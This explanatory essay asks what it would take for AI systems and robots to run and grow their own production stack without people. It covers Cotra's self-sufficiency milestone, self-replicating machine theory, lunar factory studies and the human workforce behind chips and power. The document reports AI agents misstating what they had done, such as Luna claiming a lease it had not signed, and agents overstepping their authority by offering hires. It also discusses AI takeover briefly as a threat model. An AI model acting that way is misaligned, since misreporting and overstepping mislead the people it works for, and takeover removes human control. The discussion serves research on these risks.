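# Self-reproducing machines and the end of AI's dependence on people

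## What would it mean for an AI not to need people?

Artificial intelligence today depends on people at every level. A system such as Claude or ChatGPT is a program that runs on specialised chips in data centres, which draw power from an electricity grid. The chips and the grid depend on mines, refineries, factories, ships and repair crews. The AI production stack is everything needed to make and run AI, from the mine to the server. People design, build and repair this stack and decide what it is for. Researchers who study the long-term effects of AI ask what would change if AI systems and robots could do all of this by themselves, including how such an industry would work, how fast it could grow, and what control people would still have over it.

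Suppose every human died tonight and nothing else in the world changed. Today's AI systems would keep running for a while, since a server does not need anyone in the room. Then a fuel delivery would fail to arrive or a cooling pump would seize, and nobody would come to fix the problem. The programs would still be intact on the disks, but there would be no electricity to run them.

### Two versions of the test

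Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, turned this thought experiment into a definition in January 2026. She defines a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, together with the chips they run on, the industry that makes and powers those chips, and the robots that build and maintain that industry, that "could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely" if every human suddenly died. Cotra later debated the idea with Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has long covered self-driving cars and delivery robots. Their *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* uses a slightly different wording, in which the AIs need no "cognitive or physical inputs" from human labour to keep growing their numbers.

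In footnotes to her original definition, Cotra explains that "indefinitely" means until the AIs reach hard physical limits. She expects that this would involve colonising space, but a reader who thinks that impossible can substitute the largest AI population that the Earth could support. She also means the definition as a minimal threshold, so it doesn't require the AIs to get any smarter. She thinks a self-sufficient population would soon train much more capable successors, but she deliberately leaves this out of the definition.

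Cotra proposed a new milestone because she was dissatisfied with an old one, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. People had been arguing over whether existing models already qualified. Cotra thought they did not, but also that the term had become too vague to be worth arguing over. OpenAI's definition covers only "most" valuable work, so a system could meet it and still lose power because it could not repair the power lines.

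Cotra's other reason is her professional interest in takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control over the world against human wishes, whether or not people survive. AIs that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient would also destroy themselves. This constraint applies only to takeovers that end in human extinction, and Cotra says AIs might seize control while still relying on people for important physical tasks.

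Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, had already defined AGI by a similar test. As translated in ChainCatcher's *Vitalik*, the test is roughly whether an AI loaded into a robot body could carry on civilisation by itself if all humans suddenly vanished. Buterin regards this as the line between a tool that always needs human input and a self-sufficient form of life. He distinguishes it from superintelligence, which he defines as the point at which a human in the loop no longer adds anything to the result, as has happened in board games. An AI could therefore become able to manage without people long before they stopped adding anything to its results.

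Buterin assumes that the AI has a robot body and asks what it could do with it, whereas Cotra counts only the robots, factories and power stations that exist on the day the people die. Her milestone therefore depends on deployment as well as ability. AI systems might be able to run every part of the stack while people still build and maintain the power stations. If those people died, the AIs might not manage to build and place the robots they needed before the grid failed, though Cotra adds that they might find some ingenious way around the problem.

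Cotra sees an advantage in defining this technical milestone by what companies have installed. She expects AI companies and chipmakers to race to automate their own production as soon as AIs can do all of it, because their industry is lightly regulated and keen on new technology. She also reasons that an AI company with slow suppliers could take over the work itself. Anyone who doubts this disagrees with her about what will happen, not just about how to define the milestone. Lee doubts it, having watched pavement delivery robots work well but spread slowly.

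### Surviving and growing

The AIs in the thought experiment would have to keep themselves running and grow. Because machines wear out, the AIs would need to operate robots that maintain the power supply, the buildings and the chips, and eventually replace them. In Cotra's illustration, growing means mining high-purity quartz, making silicon wafers from it, etching the wafers into chips, and constructing new buildings and power sources for the chips. To grow by many orders of magnitude, the AIs would also have to find substitutes as they ran short of one material after another, cope with the heat and pollution from their own industry, and guard against rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms. Cotra thinks this would take them well beyond existing human science.

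An AI population of fixed size would still need new chips to replace those that fail, so it would need a working version of nearly every factory that a growing population needs. An AI that could keep its existing hardware running but could not make spare parts would depend on a stockpile. A large stockpile might last for years, but the AI would not be self-sufficient.

Copying its own software doesn't free an AI from needing people, because it adds no computers to the world. A living thing that reproduces makes a new body along with a new set of instructions, and an AI's body is its hardware and the industry that produces it. Closure is the degree to which a set of machines can make all the materials, parts and instructions that go into a copy of itself. Without people, today's AI production stack has very little closure.

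### What people supply

Much of what people contribute to the stack is thinking. Engineers design the next chip and work out why a batch has failed, researchers train the next model, and managers decide where a new plant should go. People also do physical work, such as digging, carrying, fitting, cleaning and repairing. Lee mentions climbing telephone poles to replace fibre-optic cable and moving through crawl spaces to connect it.

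Cotra's definition covers both of these. It does not mention the institutions that people provide, such as property, payment and legal permission, which are easy to overlook until an AI tries to do without them. Andon Labs, a start-up that puts AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) in charge of small businesses, opened a shop in San Francisco under an agent named Luna. Luna claimed to have signed the lease, but the law required a human notary, according to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* reports that when a worker asked for a small advance on her pay, Luna offered to send it through the payment service Venmo, where it had no account. Luna chose the shop's staff, but Andon Labs is their legal employer, according to Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run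 vending machine*.

Institutions may be the last thing people supply to AI. In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Possible and Deadly*, Tivy (2023) imagines a closed loop in which robots staff the mines and factories and make all their own components. At the limit, Tivy thinks, humans would be left only with unproductive roles such as ownership, legal responsibility and taxation. These roles would last only while people held some real advantage in power over the machines, or while the machines' built-in aims upheld them.

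In the thought experiment, though, most of this need disappears along with the people. A notary's signature protects an agent's claim against other humans, and with no humans left, the claim would need no protection. So an AI could rely on human law and human banks throughout its daily business and still pass Cotra's test. But institutions also coordinate production, and that would still have to happen. Quartz miners now use prices and contracts to decide how much to dig, and chip makers use them to decide what to make. Without prices and contracts, the AIs would have to do that thinking themselves.

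### Why a solvent AI is still a dependent one

An AI that earns enough to support itself can look as if it no longer needs anyone. The best-documented case is a small office shop that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, set up with Andon Labs and had a version of Claude run. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the shop lost money in its first phase, but that loss-making weeks largely disappeared in the second, which used newer models, better tools and stricter procedures.

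By the ordinary standard of a small business, this was a recovery, but people delivered the goods and stacked the shelves throughout. The agent was given no way to make payments itself, so that a person would check each purchase. Staff also had to correct its mistakes. The agent and a second AI acting as its chief executive were ready to agree a fixed price for onions to be bought months later, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. The agent also tried to hire an employee as a security officer at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage, and another employee had to explain that it had no authority to hire people.

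Andon Labs has since given its agents more freedom to hire. Lichtenberg reports that the lead agent for its café posted the job advertisements, screened the applicants, interviewed them by phone and made the offers. But the San Francisco shop shows that freedom to hire does little to reduce an agent's dependence on people. Entrepreneur reports that Luna began with $100,000 and was down $62,000 after four months, and that the shop had yet to turn a profit. Luna approved every request for time off, including some last-minute ones that left nobody to work, so the shop had to close on those days. One of the three employees, who unlocks the door each morning and fills the shelves, did some of the thinking as well as the physical work. She said that she had to "boss the boss" because Luna forgot things.

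Agents can also pay people for individual tasks in the physical world through a website named RentAHuman. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* mentions one agent that was helping to run a convention, noticed that the beer was running low and paid someone to bring more. But money buys a delivery or a repair only if somebody takes the job, so an AI business that expands in this way may come to depend on more people than it did when it was poor. A self-sufficient AI population would not need money at all. An agent that earns money usually depends on others to run its model, too. EtherWorld's *Vitalik Pushes Back on “Sovereign AI” as Web4 Essay Sparks Debate*, an account of Buterin's reply to a developer who said he had built an AI that earned its own existence, notes that many supposedly autonomous systems run on models and servers that other companies control.

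### From full dependence to none

Between the present arrangement and complete self-sufficiency there is a good deal of room, and four stages mark it out.

1. People do the thinking and the physical work. AI is a tool that helps them with both.
2. AI does the thinking and people do the physical work. This is AI-directed human labour. Cotra pictures workers with cameras on their heads and earpieces in their ears, who need no special training because the AI has the knowledge and tells them what to do. Lee accepts that a whole society could in principle run this way well before robots could take over, and hopes that people would not put up with it.
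3. Machines do nearly everything, with a small human remainder. Much of the work has passed to specialised machines and to general-purpose robots, which can switch between many physical tasks without anyone rebuilding them. Someone still has to carry the parts to the robot, unload the self-driving lorry, or be on hand at a particular mine in Chile for the 1% of the job that the machine there cannot do.
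4. The AIs need no people at all. If everyone died, the stack would keep running and growing.

The required workforce, meaning the number of people a given population of AI systems needs to keep going, falls along the way. Cotra and Lee differ widely on how low it could go in the third stage. Cotra suspects that weaker milestones, based on how far this number has fallen, will be more useful to policymakers than the final one.

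The case for this order is that AI-directed human labour requires only advances in cognitive ability, whereas an autonomous robot factory also requires capable robots, as *The industrial explosion*, an essay on how automated industry might expand, points out. A small experiment at Anthropic fits this pattern. In August 2025, two teams of employees, none of them robotics experts, tried to make a four-legged robot fetch a beach ball, one team with Claude's help and one without. Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch*, then gave most of the same tasks to a newer Claude model working almost alone. The model took less than ten minutes to complete four tasks that had taken the unaided team 361 minutes and the aided team 181. These were mainly programming tasks, such as connecting to the robot's camera and getting it to recognise the ball. The model did badly at nudging the ball back,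 which requires constant small corrections, though people steering by hand had managed it with some practice. One robot and a few tasks are weak evidence about a whole industry, but in this experiment the model was much better at programming the robot than at using it to move the ball.

This order is therefore likely but not guaranteed. In parts of industry, machines took over the physical work first, and Tivy observes that many firms already keep their human workers for tasks that need judgement and flexibility. Different parts of the stack can therefore be at different stages at the same time. There may also be a way to skip the third stage. Cotra thinks it plausible that very capable AIs, directing people and robots, could develop tiny self-replicating machines closer to biology than to today's factories, and so would never need hundreds of millions of robots. Lee does not rule this out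 but suspects it would take a different kind of technology and a long time.

The arrival of the last stage would not be obvious either. Cotra expects an ambiguous period in which AIs do most of the research, robots are common, and people still do some tasks in the stack, but it is unclear how irreplaceable those people are. A worker in a nearly automatic factory may be there because no machine can do the job, because the law requires a human, or because nobody has updated the rota. An observer could find it hard to tell which. Removing everyone would answer the question, but no one can run that experiment. Buterin concedes that his own version of the test is very hard to measure. Cotra would instead like a detailed map of the stack, with a running estimate of how many people could leave it today without affecting the AIs.

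## What must a set of machines be able to do to reproduce itself?

Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872) imagines a country that gave up most of its machinery for fear that machines would evolve past people. The scholar who persuaded the country to do this answers the objection that machines cannot breed by pointing to red clover, which has a reproductive system even though it needs bumble-bees to carry its pollen. He grants that machines so far have only "the germ of a true reproductive system", with people doing the work of the bee. By that standard, the AI production stack already reproduces. The harder problem is what machines would need to reproduce without people.

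### A description used twice

*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the report of a NASA summer study, collects the usual arguments that no machine could copy itself. One is that a maker must be more complex than the thing it makes, just as an assembly line can build cars but cars can't build an assembly line. Another is that a machine would need a description of itself to work from. The description would be part of the machine, so it would have to include a description of the description, and so on without end.

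The mathematician John von Neumann, who had already modelled how fast an economy grows if it reinvests everything, answered both arguments in a September 1948 lecture. His collected works reprint it as *The General and Logical Theory of Automata* (1963). *From Idea to Reality*, a history of early work on self-reproducing machines, describes his design as having a building unit, a copying unit, a control unit and a tape that carries information.

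A is the builder, B is the copier, C is the controller, and d(X) is a tape that describes a machine X. When A reads d(X), it builds X. B copies any tape it receives, whatever the tape contains. C runs A and B in the right order. When A+B+C is loaded with d(A+B+C), A reads the tape and builds a new A+B+C, which has no tape yet. B then copies the tape, and C puts the copy into the new machine and switches it on. The original machine, consisting of A+B+C and d(A+B+C), has now made an exact copy of itself.

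The tape describes only A, B and C, so the regress never starts. The tape doesn't need to describe itself because B can copy its marks without interpreting them, as a photocopier does with a page of text. Similarly, a living cell reads its DNA to make proteins and separately copies the DNA for its offspring.

The argument about complexity also fails, because A builds whatever its tape describes, and that can be more elaborate than A+B+C. If the tape also includes plans for a drill, the offspring will be able to drill as well as reproduce. Any change to the tape passes to later generations, so a line of such machines could evolve.

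Von Neumann proved that this works in an artificial world, a grid of squares in which each square is in one of 29 states and changes according to the states of its neighbours. He died before finishing the work, and his colleague Arthur Burks completed it as *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966). One machine with its tape would fill about 200,000 squares, far too many for the computers of the time. The first working version, somewhat simplified from the original, appeared only in 1995, and Pesavento describes it in *von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine*.

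Later theorists found that a machine could reproduce without a stored description of itself. Richard Laing, who afterwards joined the NASA study, showed that a machine could build a small inspector to move over the machine's body and list every component, then copy itself from that list. Freitas and Gilbreath think that a real factory should use von Neumann's method because it is simpler.

### Where do the parts come from?

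In the 1948 lecture, von Neumann split the problem into the nature of the elementary parts, which he took as given, and how to organise them, which he concentrated on. In his informal version, the machine floats in a sea of spare parts. It picks one up and checks it against the tape. If the part is the wrong kind, the machine throws it back and tries another.

This makes the logic clear, but it leaves out most of what a factory does. *From Idea to Reality* notes that von Neumann's design has no source of energy and no means of repairing itself. Von Neumann knew that the choice of parts decides how hard the problem is, and warned against making them too large or too small. Freitas and Gilbreath give an example of parts that are much too large. A working robot takes a fuse from a conveyor belt and plugs it into the next robot in a row, which is complete except for that fuse. There are now two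 working robots, but whoever built the second did nearly all the work. At the opposite extreme, a machine might start from a gas of loose atoms. Real cases lie in between, so it makes more sense to ask how much order a machine needs in its surroundings than whether it reproduces.

So there is no logical obstacle to a self-reproducing machine, and the remaining problems are engineering ones about parts, materials and power. The 1980 summer study was the first serious attempt to work on them. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), the organisers had meant to avoid the topic because it was so controversial. In the third week, NASA's head, Robert Frosch, arrived and insisted that somebody should look at it, and four participants broke away to form their own team.

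### Closure

The team's central idea was closure, or how much of a copy of itself a set of machines can make. Freitas and Gilbreath divide it into matter, energy and information. For matter, the machines must be able to turn available raw materials into every component. For energy, they must generate enough power in the right form, so they must also build each copy's power supply. For information, they must direct the whole process themselves. If operators on Earth steer the robots in a lunar factory, the factory has only partial information closure.

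The study's test for each part is whether the factory can make it, make enough of it, and make it fast enough. A factory might be able to produce a ball bearing but not the 5,000 that a copy needs. Or it might produce all 5,000, but so slowly that the old machines wear out before the new ones are ready.

Suppose an engineer planning a factory finds that none of its machines can cut gears. She adds a gear-cutting machine, but the factory can't make all of that machine's parts, so she adds a grinder, and then something to make the grinding wheels. Will the list of machines ever end?

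The study gives a condition. Let r be the average number of new parts that the designer has to add for each part already on the list. If the list starts with 1,000 parts, the first round adds 1,000r, the second adds 1,000r², and so on. The total is

1,000 × (1 + r + r² + r³ + …) = 1,000 / (1 − r),

provided that r is below 1. At r = 0.5 the list ends at 2,000 parts, and at r = 0.9 it ends at 10,000. At r = 0.99 it reaches 100,000, and at r = 1 or above it never ends. A slightly worse design can therefore mean a very much larger factory. A modern jet aircraft has more than 200,000 unique parts, Freitas and Merkle note, so the starting list may be long as well.

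There is good reason to think r can be below 1. A lathe makes many kinds of part, and different machines contain the same screws, shafts and motors, so each addition to the list should need fewer new items than the one before. Georg von Tiesenhausen, a member of the team, and his colleague Wesley Darbro similarly argued that a finite set of machines can make any machine. But that set could still be the size of a national economy. Freitas and Gilbreath say that nobody knows the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy.

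Existing industry shows that closure of matter and energy is possible at some size. Freitas and Merkle point out that American factories, taken together, can evidently make more American factories, since that is how the present ones were made. Although those factories are full of people, Freitas and Merkle count any system that produces all of its own structure as replicating itself, whoever controls it. That is a reasonable definition of replication, but meeting it doesn't show that a system would pass Cotra's test, in which the people have died and can no longer control it.

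As evidence that machines could reproduce without information from people, Freitas and Merkle cite computer viruses and artificial-life programs, which copy themselves with no human direction. This evidence seems much weaker. A virus only has to copy a short file on a computer that people built and maintain, while a set of machines reproducing itself would also have to diagnose faults in its equipment, such as a furnace that keeps cracking its moulds.

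### The lunar factory

The team applied these ideas to a design for a factory on the Moon, where human labour would be very expensive. A 100-ton "seed" lands and spends its first year unpacking. Five paving robots melt the soil into a floor of basalt slabs. Mining robots dig a ring-shaped pit around the site and carry the soil to a chemical plant, which separates it into metals, oxygen and reagents. Casting machines and lasers shape the parts, other robots assemble them, and a roof of solar cells provides power. The finished factory is about 120 metres across and draws about 1.7 megawatts. It then produces 100 tons of its own components a year, enough for one copy.

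The team assumed the 100 tons and the one year at the start. A hundred tons was roughly what four Apollo missions could have landed, and it fell within the range of earlier estimates. The subsystems added up to between 63 and 146 tons, which is roughly consistent with that assumption. The power estimate ranged more widely, from about 0.5 to 11.5 megawatts. The one year was a trial value, and all the study's growth projections depend on it.

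If each unit builds one copy a year, there are N = 2^(T−1) units after T working years, and if each produces 100 tons a year, their total output is 100N tons a year. The NASA report and the online draft of Freitas and Zachary (1981), a conference paper on the same design, both print the projected output as 100 log₂N. This must be a mistake, because for the 512 units in year 10 the printed formula gives 900 tons, while the report's own table lists 51,200, which is 100 × 512.

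Even 51,200 tons is far below the figure in the paper's text, which is about a million tons a year after ten years and more than 4 billion after 18. The paper compares the second figure to the entire industrial output of humanity. Both figures depend on a faster schedule, in which all the units work together on the next one, and it starts to help as soon as it is finished. With N units sharing the job, building another takes about 1/N of a year, and the total grows by a factor of about 2.72 a year instead of 2. The table then gives 1.24 million tons in year 10 and 3.69 billion in year 18, a little short of the 4 billion in the text. Plain doubling, in which each unit builds its own copy, gives 13 million tons in year 18, about 280 times less. These are working years, each of which takes two calendar years, so year 18 comes 36 years after the landing.

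Replication keeps most of its appeal even after these corrections. An earlier NASA working group had considered how to make a million tons of solar cells on the Moon, starting with 100 tons of equipment. It estimated that this would take 6,000 years if the machines made only solar cells, but less than 20 if they made more machines first.

### The last few per cent

To assess how much of a copy such a factory could make, the study calculated how many kilograms of lunar soil the factory must process to get enough of each chemical element for one kilogram of machinery. This amount is R = O / (E × I), where O is the element's share of the machine, I is its share of the soil, and E is the fraction that the process recovers, which the study set at 0.93. Iron makes up 13.2% of the soil in the study's data, so a machine that was half iron would need about 4 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machinery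 for its iron. Copper makes up only 14.4 parts per million, so a machine that was just 1% copper would need about 750 kilograms for its copper. If the factory extracts every element from the same soil, the element with the highest R determines how much soil it has to dig.

The study then compared three mixes of elements. A machine with the same mix of 84 elements as American industry would need 2,984 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machine. A simpler mix of 28 elements would need 1,631, and the factory's own design, which uses only 18, would need 45. All three reach 90% closure with between 2 and 14 kilograms of soil, so most of the digging is for the last tenth of the material.

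For this reason Freitas and Gilbreath suggest that it may be cheaper to stop at 90–95% and ship in the rest. They call the imports "vitamin parts", by analogy with vitamin C, which humans must eat because, unlike most other vertebrates, they can't make it. Earlier studies of manufacturing in space had found that 90–96% closure was attainable, but for factories that made other products and did not copy themselves, so these figures do not measure the closure of any replicator. Freitas and Merkle report that the lunar team aimed for 100% closure of materials, parts and energy, though not necessarily of information, and that its design included a 7-ton plant for making microchips.

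Microchips are the classic vitamin part. The engineer George Friedman, whom Freitas and Merkle quote, pointed out that it takes many tons of equipment to make a few ounces of chips. A small factory that made its own chips would have to use much of its capacity to copy chip-making equipment, which it could avoid by importing a few kilograms of chips.

That makes sense for one factory but works poorly for a growing population of them. If the factories double every year from a 100-ton seed and import only 4% of each copy by mass, the first copy needs 4 tons from Earth. By the end of the fifth year, total imports weigh more than the seed did. In the tenth year, the factories turn out 51,200 tons and need about 2,000 tons of imports, twenty times the mass of the seed. Friedman observed that 96% closure cuts the material shipped to the Moon by a factor of 25, but a population that doubles every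 year grows by that factor in less than five years. If imports remain a fixed percentage of each copy, however small, they grow as fast as the machines do, so eventually either the supplier grows at the same rate or the machines stop multiplying.

Percentages by mass also understate dependence. A robot without its chips might be 99.9% complete by weight, but it would not move. Some people therefore see vitamin parts as a possible safety measure, since whoever controls a small but essential import can limit how many machines are built with it.

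### Starting crude and improving

In *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (2016), Metzger, Muscatello and two colleagues at NASA's Kennedy Space Center propose a way round the problem. They would send a small set of machines to the Moon rather than a complete replicator. The set could not copy itself, but each generation of machines would build a better one until the industry no longer needed imports.

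The first generation weighs about 7.7 tonnes. It has five small excavators, two chemical plants, a metal refinery, a machine for making solar cells, eight 3D printers and three humanoid robots that people steer from Earth. It can refine only poor alloys, so the second generation has to be two and a half times as heavy to do the same work, and its electronics still come from Earth. The paper compares this to landing on the Moon with modern tools, building machines of the 1700s, and then working forward to the technology of the 2000s within a few decades. Progress should be faster than it was the first time because most of the technology has already been invented.

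Chip-making comes late in the sequence. The third generation makes 90% of its electronics by mass but imports the chips. The fourth builds lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and controls them with chips from Earth. The fifth makes its own chips, which are expected to be cruder than Earth's but good enough, and the sixth makes everything.

The cheaper version of the plan lands 12 tonnes from Earth over about 20 years and leaves 156 tonnes of equipment and 60 humanoid robots on the Moon. Running the machines at full speed throughout requires landing 41 tonnes and produces up to 40,000 tonnes of equipment and 100,000 robots. In a run of the model without local chip-making, the mass of imports grew exponentially, as in the calculation above.

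The model is a spreadsheet, and the paper calls the assessment very rough. The results are sensitive to printing speed and to how much of the lunar month the solar cells work. Each 3D printer is assumed to produce half a kilogram an hour, but the commercial printers of the time managed 0.10 to 0.15. At the commercial speed, one generation could take ten years to build the next, so the paper suggests using the printers to make moulds and casting most of the parts. If the solar cells work for 40% of the lunar month instead of 70%, the final industry is less than a tenth of the size. The 12-tonne figure also leaves out the cost of developing the machines and of the operators on Earth, whose numbers must rise with the number of robots until the robots can work unsupervised. In the early generations, people therefore direct machines that do the physical work, which is the reverse of AI directing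 human labour.

Metzger and colleagues also reject the idea of a factory that copies itself whole, and this may be their most useful point. No business or industry on Earth reproduces that way. A steelworks sells steel to builders, who also buy cement and cranes from other firms, and some of what they build is new steelworks. Similarly, one laboratory on the Moon could make chips and ship them to every site there. Metzger and colleagues think such networks are probably more efficient and easier to start than a factory that copies itself.

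If closure is a property of the whole network, there is little sense in asking whether a particular factory or robot can reproduce. Each site may depend heavily on the others. This makes closure easier to reach, because the network needs only one plant for each difficult part, but it also makes the network fragile, because every site would depend on that plant.

### What people have built

The NASA team proposed a series of demonstrations that make a convenient scale for judging real machines. In phase A, a robot assembles a copy of itself from parts that people supply, and the copy must then do the same to show that it can also reproduce. In phase B, the robot also assembles useful products. In phase C, it receives only metal bars, sheets and ingots, so it must make its own parts and those of the machines that make them. In phase D, it starts from soil and ore. The team expected each of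 the last two phases to be much harder than anything before it. Frosch left NASA when the presidency changed in 1981, and the agency never funded the programme.

Some very simple machines had already copied themselves by then. In the late 1950s Lionel Penrose made blocks that hooked together when shaken in a tray, in the same pattern as a pair already joined, and Homer Jacobson did something similar with a model railway. Both belong near the fuse-fitting end of the scale, because each unit was almost complete before copying began.

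Industry has come closer in some ways, but its factories still rely on people. Ford's River Rouge complex near Detroit, begun in 1918, turned ore, coal and rubber into finished cars, and Freitas and Merkle credit it with nearly complete closure in making them. But it produced cars, which cannot build another factory. In 1980 the Japanese company Fanuc announced a plant in which robots would make robots. According to Freitas and Zachary, the plant would need 100 supervisors at first and 200 after five years, less than a tenth of the workforce of an ordinary factory with the same output.

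The best-known recent attempt is RepRap, an open-source 3D printer that prints parts for more RepRaps. Ellery reported in *Are Self-Replicating Machines Feasible?* (2016) that RepRap printed its own plastic parts, its simplest structural pieces, but could not make its metal rods, motors, sensors or electronics. It also could not assemble a new printer, find raw materials or generate power. On the NASA scale, it did a little of phase C and none of phase A, since people assembled every copy.

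Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Canada, nevertheless thought self-replicating machines were within reach. He regarded the electric motor as the key, because lathes, drills, pumps, vehicles and robot arms are all largely arrangements of motors. His group's attempts to print one show how hard it can be to make a single part. The first design, in printed plastic, had too much friction. The second, in aluminium and steel, worked but turned only about once a second. The group then went back to a conventional motor, whose core is made of thin steel layers separated by insulation. It printed the steel layers, but only with struts joining them, which would let stray currents flow through the core.

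Ellery ruled out modern chips for the electronics because he judged a chip factory "totally infeasible" as part of a self-replicating system. Such a factory costs around 10 billion and uses about 30 different physical and chemical processes, with a long list of reagents. He looked instead at simple circuits, relays and vacuum tubes, which a machine might be able to print. This follows the closure literature's general advice to use fewer materials, processes and kinds of part.

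The advice is good for a mining robot, which could probably dig with a crude controller, but it doesn't work for an AI population, because models like today's run on advanced chips and would not run on vacuum tubes. Advanced chips are the part that every designer of self-replicating machines would most like to import, but the AI production stack exists to make them.

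## How many people does today's AI need, and for what?

Nobody knows how many people it takes to make AI chips and keep them running. In her debate with Lee, Cotra guessed that today's AI population needs tens of millions of people. She gave no breakdown, and Lee did not dispute the figure. She wanted a detailed map of the stack, but none existed then and nobody appears to have published one since. Company reports and research on how staff illness affects power companies give some idea of what such a map would contain.

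### From quartz to a working server

An AI chip starts as quartz. Miners dig up the rock, furnaces turn it into silicon, and chemical plants purify the silicon. Another furnace melts it in a crucible and draws it into a single large crystal, which a saw cuts into thin discs called wafers. The furnaces and saws run largely by themselves, so people mostly load, check and repair them. The purest quartz goes into the crucibles, and much of it comes from mines around one town, Spruce Pine in North Carolina.

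The wafers go to a chip factory, often one owned by Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). Companies such as Nvidia and Google design AI chips but mostly send the designs to TSMC instead of trying to reproduce its know-how, as the research group Epoch AI explains. TSMC in turn depends on fairly few suppliers. Its annual report for 2025 lists five major suppliers each for raw wafers, chemicals, gases, lithographic materials and polishing supplies.

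The factory prints circuits onto wafers with lithography machines. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest circuits. Each one weighs 180 tons and costs about $300 million, according to *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, by an engineer at a Samsung chip factory in the United States. Assembly takes four or five months, or seven to nine with installation. The work of making the machines is spread across many companies. ASML has 5,100 suppliers, including Trumpf for lasers and Zeiss for optics, according to the Soft Machines blog essay *AI and the manufacturing firm of the future*.

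People assemble these machines, install them and travel to repair them. ASML says its support engineers use AI to diagnose faults, which makes preventive maintenance more efficient, but it still needs the engineers. Evertiq's *ASML plans 1,700 job cuts despite record 2025 result and strong outlook* (2026) reports that the company plans a net cut of about 1,700 jobs, including some leadership roles, while manufacturing and customer support continue to grow.

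Inside the chip factory, a wafer goes through hundreds or thousands of steps without anyone touching it. Robots carry it between machines. At TSMC, software assigns it to its next machine, and AI systems check for defects and failing equipment. The Samsung engineer describes leading factories as fully automated except for equipment maintenance and repair.

That exception covers a lot of work. A small change at step 50 may cause a defect at step 350, and the engineer says that nobody understands these interactions well enough to simulate them. Automation has taken over the carrying, but staff still have to run real wafers, study the ones that fail, adjust the process and try again. Soft Machines notes that more than 80% of TSMC's employees in 2024 were graduates and more than half had a master's degree.

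This step is also highly concentrated. RCR Wireless' *The compute industrial complex* names TSMC, Samsung and Intel as the operators of the world's most advanced factories. TSMC could process more than 17 million wafers in 2025, with about three-quarters of that capacity in four giant factories in Taiwan.

Packaging lines mount each finished processor beside the stacks of high-bandwidth memory it needs. Nearly all of this memory comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. TSMC does much of the packaging itself and is still extending its automatic handling system from its chip factories to its packaging lines.

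The package then goes into a server, and the server into a data centre. *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that every data centre needs electricians, pipefitters, welders and cooling technicians to wire, cool and commission it. The American electrical workers' union wants to add more than 100,000 electricians to the trade. Once a data centre is running, it needs far fewer people, mainly to replace failed parts and look after the power supply and cooling.

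Electricity production is less concentrated than chip production, as *There may be powerful AI safety levers in the energy sector* observes, because many places can generate electricity and a data centre can have its own supply. People handle the fuel, staff the control rooms and repair the lines. Machines have taken over more of this work for some fuels than for others. A simple gas turbine may run for days with hardly any attention, while a coal plant needs somebody to respond to an alarm every few hours.

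GPUs, the processors that do most AI computing, last about five to seven years before they need replacing, according to the research group AI Impacts.

### Counting the workers

The table below gives headcounts for four of the largest companies in the chain. The TSMC figure is for the end of 2025, and the ASML figure is from ASML's *2025 Annual Report*. The other two are less reliable and come from Stock Analysis' *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company Limited (TSM)*, a web page that compiles company filings.

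| Step | Company | Employees | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia | 42,000 | Stock Analysis |
| Lithography machines | ASML | more than 44,000 (full-time equivalent) | ASML |
| Chip factories and packaging | TSMC | more than 90,000 | TSMC |
| Memory | Micron | 53,000 | Stock Analysis |

These add up to about 230,000 people, or around 1% of Cotra's guess. If the guess is roughly right, the table leaves out nearly everyone AI depends on. It has no figures for mining, quartz, wafers, electricity, construction, transport or data-centre staff, or for the other memory makers and ASML's thousands of suppliers.

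It is harder to decide how to count the people who support these workers. A technician in Taiwan needs food, housing and medical care, so as long as the technician is human, the required workforce includes some farmers and doctors too. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate between Cotra and Lee, said she found it very hard to separate the chips and energy that support AI from the rest of the economy. An estimate that includes farmers could be many times larger than one that counts only factory workers.

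The table also includes many people whom AI doesn't need. TSMC made 12,682 different products in 2025, including chips for phones, cars and cameras. High-performance computing brought in 58% of its revenue, but that category includes ordinary PCs. It is also hard to work out how many electricity workers AI needs. If data centres use a twentieth of the power on a line, they may need more than a twentieth of its repair crew, because the line needs a crew whoever uses the power.

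Pandemic planners have studied how many staff an essential service can lose before it stops. *Models for managing the impact of an epidemic* (2015) cites estimates that about 90% of the staff at a water treatment plant are critical to keeping it running, and that a refinery would have to shut if it lost 30% of its staff. If these figures are typical, such services have few staff to spare in the short run, so their headcounts are a reasonable guide to how many people they need today.

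Nobody seems to have an equivalent figure for the power grid, though. *Electric Power Grids Under High-Absenteeism Pandemics* lists the number of employees a utility can lose as a question for future research. *Data-driven Operation of the Resilient Electric Grid* (2020) says that studies of grid resilience concentrate on storms and cyberattacks and take the human operators for granted. The figure is also harder to estimate because the data-centre industry publishes little about the electricity, water or minerals it uses, as the IMF's *Inside the AI-Led Resource Race* (2025) finds. Cotra's map would therefore need new research on the grid as well as on chips.

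### What would fail first?

If everyone vanished, AI would lose its electricity long before it ran out of chips.

The generators on a grid have to turn in step, at 60 hertz in North America, and they slow down if demand exceeds supply. During the Texas winter storm of February 2021, the frequency stayed below 59.4 hertz for more than four minutes, according to Practical Engineering (2022). Nine minutes at that frequency would have triggered relays that disconnect power plants to prevent damage. Grid operators had to cut off customers to reduce demand.

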